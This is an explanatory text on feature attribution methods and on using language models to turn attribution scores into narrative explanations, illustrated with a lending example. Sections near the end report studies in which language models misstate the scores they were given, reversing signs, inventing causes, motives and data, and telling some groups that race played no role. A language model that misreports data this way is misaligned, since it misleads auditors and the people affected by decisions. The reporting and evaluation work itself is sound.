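A feature that is independent of the outcome can get a large score even when the model is never wrong. Suppose the features are x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where y is the outcome and n varies independently of it. The model x₁ − x₂ always returns y. For example, y could be the weight of the goods in a parcel and n the weight of the box, so that x₁ is the weight of the full parcel and x₂ the weight of the empty box. If the goods weigh 1 kilogram and the box weighs 2, the model calculates 3 − 2 = 1. With a reference of zero for both features,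 the weight of the full parcel gets a score of +3 and the weight of the box gets −2.

The −2 is faithful to the model, which does subtract the weight of the box. But the weight of the box by itself doesn't help predict the weight of the goods, and a heavier box doesn't make them lighter. Changing the number entered for the box also has a different effect from changing the box itself. If a clerk types 3 instead of 2, the prediction drops to 0. If somebody repacks the goods in a 3-kilogram box, the full parcel gets heavier too, so the prediction stays at 1.

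Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, because it removes noise from another feature. Conditional scores, which average only over cases that share the known values, don't solve the problem. Suppose y and n follow the same bell curve around zero. Someone who knows only that x₁ is 3 would split it evenly between y and n and guess 1.5 for y. Learning that x₂ is 2 then lowers the guess to 1, a change of −0.5. If x₂ is learned first, it doesn't change the guess. The score for x₂ is the average over the two orders, −0.25, which is closer to zero than before but still not zero.

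*cc-Shapley* has a medical example with the same structure. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the measured blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. In this invented population, 15 per cent have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who does. If the glucose reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99 per cent after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, but below 0.1 per cent after one with 100 grams, because the food accounts for the high reading. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative score, and a reader of the chart could conclude that it protects against diabetes.

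Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes. Once its value is known, information about one cause changes the probability of the other. In a second simulation, without the breakfast, the same effect reversed the sign of the score for body mass index. A high index was associated with more diabetes on its own, but got a negative score when considered with two blood measurements that it also influences.

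*cc-Shapley* corrects this by setting the other features artificially instead of observing them. An artificial glucose reading carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. In the parcel example, the box would also score zero, and the full parcel would score 1.25. These scores no longer sum to the prediction of 1, so the correction loses additivity. It also requires the data to include every common cause.

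Even the corrected scores don't identify causes. Glucose keeps its positive score, although in this example it is a consequence of diabetes rather than a cause. The uncorrected scores are also more useful to a doctor who wants to check that the model adjusts for breakfast, because they show that adjustment.

### Business studies that read scores as facts

The claim that borrowers with low incomes default more often is weaker than a causal claim, but it is still about borrowers, not a model. Business researchers often draw such conclusions from attribution scores. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, which they have since revised. They found that 42.5 per cent of the studies treated the scores as evidence about the outcome itself. For example, one study used SHAP scores to infer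 which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to infer what satisfies hotel guests.

Wang and colleagues counted wording such as "is associated with", so the 42.5 per cent covers more than causal claims. Their criteria were strict in other ways, since they excluded studies that limited their interpretation to the model and required studies to also derive advice for managers from the scores. The sample wasn't random. The researchers screened more than a thousand search results until they had 150 suitable papers, then added papers from leading journals. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers from those journals, which leaves about 54 per cent for the other 125.

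Wang and colleagues then tested whether scores can recover facts about the data under good conditions. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from known formulas. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and differed in the strength of one correlation between features and in the number of squared terms and interactions. For each dataset, they trained several types of model and kept the best.

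To measure direction, they raised or lowered a feature and checked whether its SHAP score moved the same way as the true outcome. This avoids the mistake of reading a positive score as a sign that more of the feature is worse. To measure strength, they ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP scores and compared this ranking with the one SHAP gives for the true formula.

On average, the scores did well on both measures, and SHAP did better than LIME, but both did much worse on some datasets. SHAP's rank correlation with the true order sometimes fell to about 0.5, and LIME sometimes got the direction right only about half the time, which is no better than chance. A researcher with a single dataset can't tell from the chart whether it is one where the scores do badly.

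SHAP did better on more accurate models. Its direction measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 higher with each additional 5 percentage points of accuracy. But an accurate model can still give misleading scores, because many different models may be equally accurate. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. If two columns are nearly the same, like the late payments and reminders in the retraining example, one model can use the first and another the second, and the column that a model ignores scores zero.

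Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

Of the properties of the data, correlation between features reduced the scores' accuracy the most. The simulations probably exaggerate this effect, because in a third of the datasets the correlation was 1, which made one feature an exact copy of another, and no method could have separated their effects. In other respects the simulations made the task easier, because every feature came before the outcome and no unrecorded cause influenced both. Real customer data may not meet these conditions, so the errors could well be larger there.

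When equally accurate models rank features differently, it's a sign that the rankings may be wrong. Across the datasets, agreement between the models' feature rankings had a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME with how well the scores recovered the true ranking. Agreement between the models' predictions had almost no correlation with it, at 0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME.

Agreement is a much weaker guide to direction, where the correlation was 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. Models can also agree and mislead in the same way, since any accurate model of the parcels would have to subtract the box. Averaging the ten models' scores is not a dependable fix either. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction measure, but the appendix reports that it made the measure significantly worse.

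Wang and colleagues recommend using attribution scores to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features linked to restaurant survival and then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions. Another study used SHAP to look for the causes of quality problems in semiconductor manufacturing and then tried out the findings in practice.

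### Readers who want to change the outcome

People without technical training also read feature scores as causal. In interviews held in 2019 for *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 laypeople in the Vancouver area mock-ups of explanations for tasks such as checking their diabetes risk or pricing a house. All the participants found feature scores easy to understand, but some assumed that the scores were causal, usually when the task was to improve the result.

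One participant saw that body weight ranked above exercise and planned to eat differently instead of going to the gym every day. Another would have focused on blood sugar because it scored higher than calorie intake, although diet affects blood sugar. The scores on the cards were placeholders, and the study doesn't report how many participants reasoned this way, so it shows only that the misreading occurs.

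People can misread counterfactual explanations in the same way. A participant who wanted to raise the price of a house chose the counterfactual card because it showed that "I can do something to increase the price". But the card showed which changes would raise the predicted price, and buyers might not pay more for the changed house. Jin and colleagues recommend that designers warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome.

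### When a change in the model points to a cause

Under some conditions, changing a feature's value in a model does show whether the feature causes the outcome in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with the number of drownings. In a model that predicts drownings from sales alone, raising the sales raises the prediction, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. If the model also receives the temperature, the sales add no further information, and changing them at a fixed temperature doesn't change the prediction.

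Cheng and colleagues generalise this for features with two values. They switch one feature on and off, keep the others as they are, and average the change in the prediction over all cases. They prove that the average is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

1. The data include every relevant variable.
2. No feature is a consequence of the outcome.
3. The model's probabilities match those in the data exactly.
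4. The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure, so that no two influences happen to cancel out.

The lender can check when each column was filled in and remove any that record events after a default, but it can't check that it has recorded every cause. If an important cause is missing but is reflected in other columns, the method finds the recorded causes and the columns that stand in for the missing one, along with some false alarms. If no column reflects the missing cause, Cheng and colleagues advise against a causal reading.

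Even an ideal model may not respond to a feature that causes the outcome indirectly. If low income led to default only by causing late payments, changing income in the model while holding late payments fixed would not change its prediction. Helping borrowers with their income would still prevent defaults, but an analyst who looked only for features that move the model would miss this.

### Adding causal knowledge to the scores

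Several variants of Shapley values use knowledge of how the features influence one another. A simpler example shows how they differ, with an applicant who doesn't rent, has 2 late payments and earns 30 thousand. This applicant's risk score is 75, which is 25 points above the reference applicant's. Suppose the lender also knows that the low income caused one of the late payments.

| Method | Late payments | Income | What the analyst must supply |
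|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 20 | 5 | Only the reference |
| Causal Shapley values | 15 | 10 | A causal diagram and how strongly features respond |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 10 | 15 | Which features come first and how they are related |

Causal Shapley values account for how changing one feature affects the others. Setting income to 30 thousand adds 5 points directly and 10 through the extra late payment. Setting late payments to 2 adds 20 points and doesn't change income, because late payments don't affect income in this example. Income therefore adds 15 points if it changes first and 5 if it changes second, an average of 10. Asymmetric Shapley values allow only orders in which causes change before their effects, so income gets the full 15 points.

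Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to both methods in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. Causal Shapley values include cases such as 2 late payments without the low income that helped to produce them. Asymmetric values always change a cause before its effects, so the cause gets no share of the points that arise only when both change.

Their own method, DAG-SHAP, scores the arrows in the causal diagram instead of the features. Using the applicant's income in the risk formula while late payments still respond to the reference income adds 5 points here. Using the applicant's income only along the arrow to late payments adds 10. This separates two effects that a single score for income would combine, but the analyst still has to supply the diagram.

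*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the diagram from the data. The PC algorithm looks for causal links among the features, and a second algorithm estimates their strength. This spares the analyst the difficult task of drawing the diagram, but different diagrams often fit the same data. When Flaxman and colleagues used PC to estimate effects in simulated tables, the correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.47 for 5 features and 0.16 for 13. They didn't test *Causal SHAP*, but their result is a reason to be careful with any method that relies on a learned diagram.

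All the divisions in the table explain the risk score. If high earners actually repay because their jobs are secure, crediting income with 15 points describes the cause of repayment no better than crediting it with 5. Another variant, do-Shapley, replaces the prediction with the real outcome, but it needs the complete causal model. In simple simulations where that model was supplied, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.59 for causal Shapley values. In the breakfast example, do-Shapley gives every feature zero because none of them causes diabetes. Those scores would be correct for somebody looking for a treatment, but they would not help with a diagnosis.

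### Estimating effects without a diagram

FADO doesn't explain a prediction. It reads a whole table of data and estimates how much the outcome would change on average if somebody changed each column:

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y

Here Y is the outcome, σ_Y is its standard deviation, and "do" means that somebody sets the feature instead of observing it. The values +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's average.

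Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on tables simulated from 11 families of causal models, for which they could calculate the true effects. The network relies on the assumptions built into these simulations instead of a causal diagram supplied by the user. When several causal models fit a table equally well, the network's answer depends on how common each model was in training.

The researchers tested FADO on five small causal patterns, with 50 simulated datasets for each. The lending examples in this table are illustrations, and the numbers are averages from the tests:

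| Pattern | Lending example, with the scored feature last | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Job loss leads to default: job loss | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Common cause, recorded | Job security affects income and default: income | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Start of a chain | Low income leads to late payments, which lead to default: low income | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Middle of a chain | The same chain: late payments | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
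| Effect of the outcome | Default leads to collection letters: letters | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Common effect | Illness and default both lead to a lower credit limit: the lower limit | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

SHAP scores don't measure causal effects, so the relevant comparison is which features they single out, not how large the scores are. SHAP scored collection letters and the lower credit limit about as high as a real cause, because both help to predict default. It gave the start of the chain a low score, because the model could use late payments instead. It handled the common cause well only because that cause was in the table. FADO found every cause and estimated almost no effect for the other features, but it underestimated the real effects, two of them by about half.

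In larger simulations with 5 features, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects when the relationships were linear and the noise didn't follow a bell curve, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. FADO's correlation fell to 0.79 with bell-curve noise, because it is then generally impossible to tell from the data which variable influences which. It fell to 0.83 when there were unrecorded common causes. SHAP's results hardly changed between versions of the method.

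FADO did worse outside the simulations. One test used data from a real marketing experiment, in which a company randomly chose which customers to e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing the outcome plus noise, to imitate information that leaks in after the event. SHAP ranked this column first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, although the true effect was zero. FADO estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, while the experiment found +0.22. In a physical test with adjustable lamps, FADO gave its largest effect to a sensor that only measured the light.

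FADO's results look better on 124 medical and other trials, where its estimates have a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own. But random assignment had already removed the main difficulty in those trials, and CausalPFN, a method told which column is the treatment, reached 0.96. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features, not for estimating effect sizes. It could suggest which links the lender might investigate, but it couldn't show that a particular applicant would repay after a pay rise, because its estimates are averages over a population.

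### What would have to be known?

A writer can test any sentence based on attribution scores by asking what would have to be known for it to be true.

| Sentence | What would have to be known |
|---|---|
| Compared with the reference applicant, income raised the risk score by 5 points | The model's outputs for the combinations of the two applicants' values |
| With an income of 40 thousand entered, the risk score would be 80 | The result of one more run |
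| Borrowers with low incomes default more often | The repayment records, without any model |
| Low income leads to default | The result of an experiment, or enough data on whatever affects both income and repayment |
| This applicant would repay with a higher income | How income affects repayment, and that it does so for this person |

Verbs such as "drives" and "affects" need care because they can describe an effect on either the risk score or the outcome. "Late payments drive risk" could mean that late payments raise the lender's risk score or that they make people default. A writer who knows only the scores can say that late payments raise the model's risk score.

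To make the stronger claim, the lender has to collect other evidence. It can't assign incomes at random, but it could offer a randomly chosen group of borrowers a payment date just after payday. If fewer of them paid late and fewer defaulted, the lender would know that the new date helps. It would still need to rule out other ways the date could prevent defaults before concluding that late payments cause them.

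## How people explain everyday events, and how scores are turned into stories

Writers readily use verbs such as "drives" when they report attribution scores, partly because people usually explain an event by saying what caused it. If Anna arrives late at work and a colleague asks why, she might say that she left her ticket at home, went back for it and missed her train. She wouldn't list everything that affected her journey, with a number of minutes for each item.

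### What people expect from an explanation

Philosophers and psychologists have long studied answers like Anna's. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject for researchers who want computers to explain themselves. Most of the scholars he covers hold that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened rather than something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

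Speakers often leave out the foil, the alternative they have in mind. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than Michael. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It doesn't help somebody who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since the heat would have been a reason for that too.

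A foil also makes the answer shorter. A program that sorts pictures of small animals may need the number of legs, eyes and wings to recognise a beetle, but the six legs are enough to explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider". Lipton added that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, because otherwise too many differences stand out. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that not every why-question has a foil. In their view, people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and ask contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. The plain questions call for an unbroken chain of causes.

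Many causes usually remain even with a clear foil, and people name only one or two. After a house fire they mention the cigarette but not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. The research in Miller's survey suggests that people prefer causes that are unusual or that somebody could have controlled, so Anna mentions the forgotten ticket and not the timetable. According to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people also find an explanation more believable when it has fewer causes and covers more of what they have observed. People find statistics less satisfying than causes. An applicant told that most renters with 2 late payments get high risk scores will probably ask why.

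Explanations also depend on who is listening. The psychologist Denis Hilton described explaining as a form of conversation, in which speakers leave out what the listener already knows. Bertram Malle, another psychologist, says people want explanations both to make sense of something puzzling and to manage relations with other people. Anna may also want her answer to show that she isn't lazy. Miller points out that the two aims can conflict, because a less likely explanation may be more convincing than the true one.

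People explain human actions differently from other events, by citing what the person believed and wanted. Anna went back because she believed she needed the ticket and wanted to avoid a fine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates two meanings of "why" by asking why planets are round and why ball bearings are round. Physics explains why planets are round, but ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. A lender has aims like the designer's when it chooses a risk formula, but the formula itself has no aims.

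### A score list beside an everyday explanation

Miller argues that finding an event's causes is only part of explaining it. Displaying a chain of causes is "causal attribution", and most people could not interpret the chain without help. Someone still has to select the causes that matter for the question and fit them to what the listener knows. Miller also says attribution is often the easiest part, because the causes are inside the program. That is true of the loan formula, but the disputes over references and methods described earlier suggest it is too optimistic for large networks.

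| | Anna's answer | The loan scores of 25, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | She forgot the ticket, went back and then missed the train | None, since the rows follow the size of the scores |
| Mechanism | Going back took time | None, since the formula is not part of the list |
| Agents | Anna, who wanted to travel with a valid ticket | None |
| Selection | One cause | Every feature that the model uses |
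| Contrast | Arriving on time, as she usually does | The reference applicant |

Attribution scores most resemble everyday explanations in being contrastive, because every score depends on a reference. A reference that resembles the case, as Lipton's condition requires, can make the list of features as short as an everyday answer. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with somebody who also rents and earns 30 thousand but has no late payments. That person scores 55, so late payments get all 30 points of the difference and the other features get zero. A comparison with the average applicant tends to produce a long list, because almost everybody differs from the average in many small ways.

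A list does better when a prediction has many small influences. If each of a model's 40 features adds 1 point to somebody's score, an account that names only two of them leaves out 38 points and makes those two seem far more important than they are. A list also includes the features that lowered the score and lets a reader compare the sizes of the influences. These are good reasons to use a list for checking a model, even if few people would explain an everyday event, such as a late arrival, that way.

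### What readers add

People who get a bare list may supply the missing parts themselves. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use Malle's research to identify those parts. They start from people's habit of treating machines as if they had minds. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers attributed human-like behaviour even to simple moving shapes. A 2021 study found the habit in both laypeople and computer science students trained in AI, and found it was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language.

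Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Because of debris on its camera, the software mistook a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. The car was driving at 50 when it hit a bump that it had not detected, and it veered off the road. The framework sorts this account into four parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the representation | Things in the world that shaped how the system represented its situation | The sign, the camera and the debris |
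| Representation | How the system represented its situation | A speed limit of 50 km/h, and a rule to stay within it |
| External causes | Things that affected the outcome but not the representation | The bump |
| Contrast case | A similar situation with a different outcome | With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly |

The contrast case can be imaginary, as here, or real, such as the same car driving safely along the same road a week earlier with a clean camera. The debris and the bump both contributed to the crash, but cleaning the camera would correct only the misread sign.

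Feature attribution shows the causes of the representation, meaning the parts of the input that mattered, but usually not how the model represented them. For text, it also doesn't show which change to the input would have changed the prediction. In another example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may assume that the country mattered and compare the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!". Another may assume it was the type of food and think of "Best fish I've ever had!". The highlight fits both assumptions, and a reader who makes the wrong one will be surprised by how the model rates other reviews.

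Readers tend to explain a highlighted word by imagining how they would have understood it themselves. If the word is "she", they may conclude that the model reacted to the person's gender, when it may have used the word only to identify which person the sentence was about. Readers may make similar guesses about "renter: +5" in the loan table. One may think of people who move often and another of people without savings, but the formula contains neither idea.

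Other methods leave different gaps. A concept-based explanation may show that a network detected whiskers in a picture of a cat. A reader will naturally assume that the cat's whiskers triggered the detection, although long blades of grass could have triggered it instead.

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the reader's idea of the model matches how the model behaves in further cases. They recommend covering all four parts and letting readers test their ideas. A reader who can enter "Indian" and "fish" in place of "Mexican" no longer has to guess how those changes affect the rating. This advice is sound, but the analysis relies on imagined readers rather than an experiment. Filling in the representation can also mislead because, as they acknowledge, a neural network may contain nothing that matches a human word.

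### From templates to language models

The simplest way to turn scores into text is a template with blanks for the names and numbers. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives the example of a borrower whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The loan amount has a score of +0.13, towards bad risk. The scores towards good risk are −0.12 for age (22), −0.04 for renting, and −0.03 each for buying a car and being female. A template turns these into sentences such as "The second most important feature is Age (22)", followed by the score.

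Text from a template can't contain invented claims, but it is stiff and repetitive. Cedro and Martens call such a text a description and argue that people need narratives, which connect the features into an account of why the model made its prediction. In their narrative for this borrower, the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, age then acts as a counterweight, and renting "further softens the initial financial concern". The conclusion that the favourable features outweigh the loan amount is correct, since they total 0.22 against 0.13, but nothing in the scores shows that the model started with the loan amount or had a concern.

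Cedro and Martens also propose seven measures of how narrative a text is. One gives higher scores to texts with causal phrases such as "therefore" and "as a result". Another is how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict when its sentences are shuffled. The increase was 52 per cent for the narrative and 40 per cent for the description, so sentence order mattered more in the narrative. A text can score well on both measures by implying causes and an order of events that the attribution scores don't contain. The measures are useful for judging style, but the content needs a separate check.

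Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the stories. In the prompt, they described the data, explained what SHAP scores mean and gave the prediction. They then asked for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about the most important features, and ended with a table of feature values and scores.

One of their published examples shows how a story can misdescribe the data. The applicant in the table rents and has less than 100 German marks in savings, but in GPT-4's story the applicant lives in "their own house" and has a "significant savings amount less than 100 DM". The researchers used the first answer they got instead of choosing the best of several.

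*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) lets users set the style of the stories. A user writes roughly five samples, and GPT-4o imitates them when it turns new scores into text. Instead of "contributes significantly to increasing the price by 16382.07 units", a user might prefer to read that a large living area adds about $16,000 to a house's predicted price. Generating and grading a story cost less than half a cent.

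In all these systems, the language model receives the scores but has no access to the model it writes about. It can report that renting added 5 points, but it has to draw on general knowledge to explain why renting should matter. Some prompts ask for such explanations. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) instructed the language model to add short suggestions about why each feature could have had its effect. In one text about football, the language model wrote that scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance. The researchers call these additions assumptions and treat them separately from errors.

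### One loan score told three ways

The loan example shows what each form adds. As a list of scores, the explanation is:

- Late payments: 2 (reference: 0), +25
- Renter: yes (reference: no), +5
- Income: 30 thousand (reference: 40 thousand), +5

The explanation could be written as a contrastive sentence: "The applicant scored 85 and the reference applicant 50, mainly because the applicant has 2 late payments and the reference applicant has none." The attribution scores support this sentence. Like an everyday explanation, it gives only one cause, leaving out renting and income, which together account for 10 of the 35 points.

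A language model might produce a story like this one, in which italics mark everything that the scores do not support:

> The applicant earns only 30 thousand a year, *so money ran short and two payments were late*. The model *first noticed* the late payments, which added 25 points to the risk score. It *then saw* that the applicant rents, which added 5 points *because renters have less to fall back on*. The low income added another 5. *Worried that the applicant would miss more payments, the model refused the loan.*

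| Unsupported clause | What it adds | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "so money ran short and two payments were late" | A cause in the applicant's life | The data contain the income and the number of late payments, but not what led to them |
| "first noticed", "then saw" | An order in time | The formula gives the same result in any order |
| "because renters have less to fall back on" | A mechanism | The formula adds points for renters with late payments, without a reason |
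| "Worried that the applicant would miss more payments" | A belief and a motive | The formula only calculates a number |
| "the model refused the loan" | An agent | The lender refuses the loan, for example because its limit is 70 |

In the framework of Jacovi and colleagues, the limit of 70 is an external cause. It affects the refusal but not the 85.

Some of the additions could be true. Low income may well have led to the late payments, and a lender could investigate that with the methods for causal claims described earlier. But a reader can't tell the additions from the supported clauses, because both have the same confident tone.

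A story could also include a true detail that the list leaves out, such as "renting made the late payments count for more". To know this, the writer would need the formula or the risk scores for all eight combinations, because the three attribution scores don't show it.

### Measuring faithfulness to the scores

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues devised the usual way to check a generated story. A second language model reads the story without seeing the scores and records each feature's rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the prediction (its sign), and its value. A program compares these entries with the original table. Accuracy for each type of entry is the number of correct entries divided by the number the story provides. If the loan story had wrongly stated that income lowered the risk, its sign accuracy would be 2 out of 3.

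The checking model was reliable in a small trial. It flagged all 60 stories that the researchers had deliberately based on scrambled scores, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 53 correct ones. Of the 60 stories the researchers wrote themselves, 7 contained errors or unclear statements about rank or sign. GPT-4o did about as well, getting roughly 98 per cent of signs correct.

The loan story, with all its unsupported clauses, would score 100 per cent on these measures because its ranks, signs and values are right. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad assumptions by measuring how improbable they were under a language model. This worked for isolated sentences, where 42 of 47 assumptions became more improbable when the researchers rewrote them to be less reasonable. The method failed for assumptions taken from misleading stories, probably because the language model that wrote those stories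 had phrased them plausibly.

Unexpected scores cause more errors. In another test, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed all the signs in the table, so that scoring goals counted against a football team. The language models changed 15 to 31 per cent of the signs back to the more intuitive direction instead of reporting them as given. Such changes would be especially harmful in an audit. The child-welfare screener who objected that missing birth dates could not be "protective" had found something worth investigating, which a story with the sign "corrected" would have hidden.

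In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found the same problem with genuine scores. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants. Each story covered the three features with the largest scores.

| Language model | Values correct (%) | Signs correct (%) | Ranks correct (%) |
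|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the story gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models made this error with more than half of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3 per cent. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 stories.

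Some of the stories also misstated the facts. When all three features favoured a student who was predicted to fail, none of them could justify the prediction. Two of the models then wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had received few, and added that this might show a lack of confidence.

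Such errors affect some groups more than others. Women in the employee data were twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini therefore got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. Changing only the employee's stated age group made hardly any difference, so the errors came from the feature values rather than the group label.

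Claude Sonnet 4.6 also assured 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants, but only 12 per cent of white ones, that gender and race had played no role. The stories were limited to 250 words, and those with this assurance mentioned 10.7 per cent of the less important features, against 23.6 per cent for the others. When the prompt left out sex, race and similar attributes, the two most faithful models showed no significant differences between groups, though with about 100 cases per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

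Sending a story back for correction removes many of the measurable errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a language model write a story, checked its ranks, signs and values in a second step, and had the writer revise it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of stories with at least one detected error fell from 30 in 100 to 3. Naming only the faulty entry worked better in this test than giving detailed instructions for fixing it, which left 8 or 9 faulty stories. Adding a critic that asked for smoother prose made the ranks less accurate on four of the five datasets.

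The figure of 3 is probably somewhat too low, because the same check was used to guide the revisions and to count the errors. The check also covers only ranks, signs and values, so a revised story can keep every invented reason.

Zytek and colleagues instead had GPT-4o grade whole stories, and its grades for accuracy matched human ones in 96 per cent of 50 test cases. Adding five handwritten samples to the prompt raised the grade for style from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4 but lowered the grade for accuracy from 4.0 to 3.1. Part of that drop may come from faulty grading. GPT-4o gave a set of stories about infected files zero for accuracy, probably because they contained phrases like "the larger file size" and it had no information about typical sizes. Similarly, nobody can check "low income" in the loan story without the reference.

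### Usable scores or invented reasons?

The 66 laypeople surveyed by Martens and colleagues found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93 per cent of cases, and the 36 data scientists did in 78 per cent. With the stories, 80 per cent of the laypeople felt more confident in their own understanding, but only 39 per cent of the data scientists did. Five data scientists objected that the stories went beyond the facts. In a separate test, people summarised predictions better with a story than with a SHAP chart.

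Results from medicine are similar. In *NEURON* (2026), narratives for clinicians scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP scores alone. The features in the narratives carried 94 per cent of the total SHAP score, so the explanations became more readable with little loss of coverage.

The best argument for generated stories is that readers will make up their own if they aren't given one. Martens and colleagues tested this with photographs that a network had misclassified, such as a lighthouse labelled "missile". Blurring the cloud behind the lighthouse changed the label. Participants wrote their own explanations, some knowing which part of the picture had affected the label and some not. About a fifth of all their explanations left that part out, whereas the generated stories always included it.

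The same experiment also gives good reason to doubt the stories. People found the generated story at least as convincing as their own in 75 per cent of cases. When the language model had no information about which part of the picture mattered, the figure was still 67 per cent. A story can evidently convince people even if it contains little information about the network it explains. Even when the model had been told what mattered, its story about the lighthouse added that the cloud might look like a missile's trail, although the blurring test showed only that the cloud mattered. The laypeople who rated the stories about tables of data had no scores to compare them with, so their approval does not show that the stories were faithful.

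Both arguments are right about different parts of a story. Plain sentences, a clear contrast and a selection of the main features make scores easier to use, and the scores can support all of them. The invented reasons and motives make the text flow, but they are also where it stops describing the model. A lender can keep the useful parts by asking for comparisons instead of reasons and by showing the list beside the text. It should also test the language model on scores that look wrong, since those are the ones it is most likely to change. If readers need to know why renting matters, the reason should come from the lender's own records or research, with its source. For the applicant, a text within these limits could read:

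> Your risk score is 85. An applicant who has no late payments, has an income of 40 thousand and does not rent would score 50. Your 2 late payments account for 25 points of the 35-point difference. Renting and your income of 30 thousand account for 5 points each.

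## Giving the explanation to the people it is for

This kind of text explains to the applicant how the score of 85 came about. The applicant probably also wants to know whether the lender's records are right and what would have led to a different decision. A loan officer and a developer need the scores for other purposes, so one display rarely suits all three.

### What each reader has to do

A developer looks for faults in the model and decides whether it is ready for use, so they must be able to repeat the calculation and trace every number to its source. The 5 points for renting, for example, come from the last term of the formula. Without that term, renting should score 0 and late payments 20. The developer therefore needs the original column names, the model version, the reference applicant and the risk scores for all eight combinations.

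A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the risk score in one case. Suppose both late payments date from a week when the applicant's bank had a computer failure. The model receives only the number of late payments, 2, so it can't take the failure into account, but the officer can. To do so, the officer needs to know how much the score depends on the late payments. The easiest way to see this is to run the model without them, which lowers the score to 55. It also helps to know how often the model is wrong about applicants with similar scores, which an attribution explanation doesn't show.

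The applicant can correct the data, object to the decision or apply again later, but can't overrule the model. To do these things, the applicant needs the values the lender used, the reasons for the refusal, somebody to contact and a statement of which changes would have led to approval. An attribution explanation provides the values and part of the reasons.

### What people infer from the scores

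Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an imaginary applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit. A neural network had given Alex a score of 31, and a higher score meant a better chance of approval. The participants answered questions about a chart of SHAP scores. They generally recognised which features mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt Alex, both of which the chart shows.

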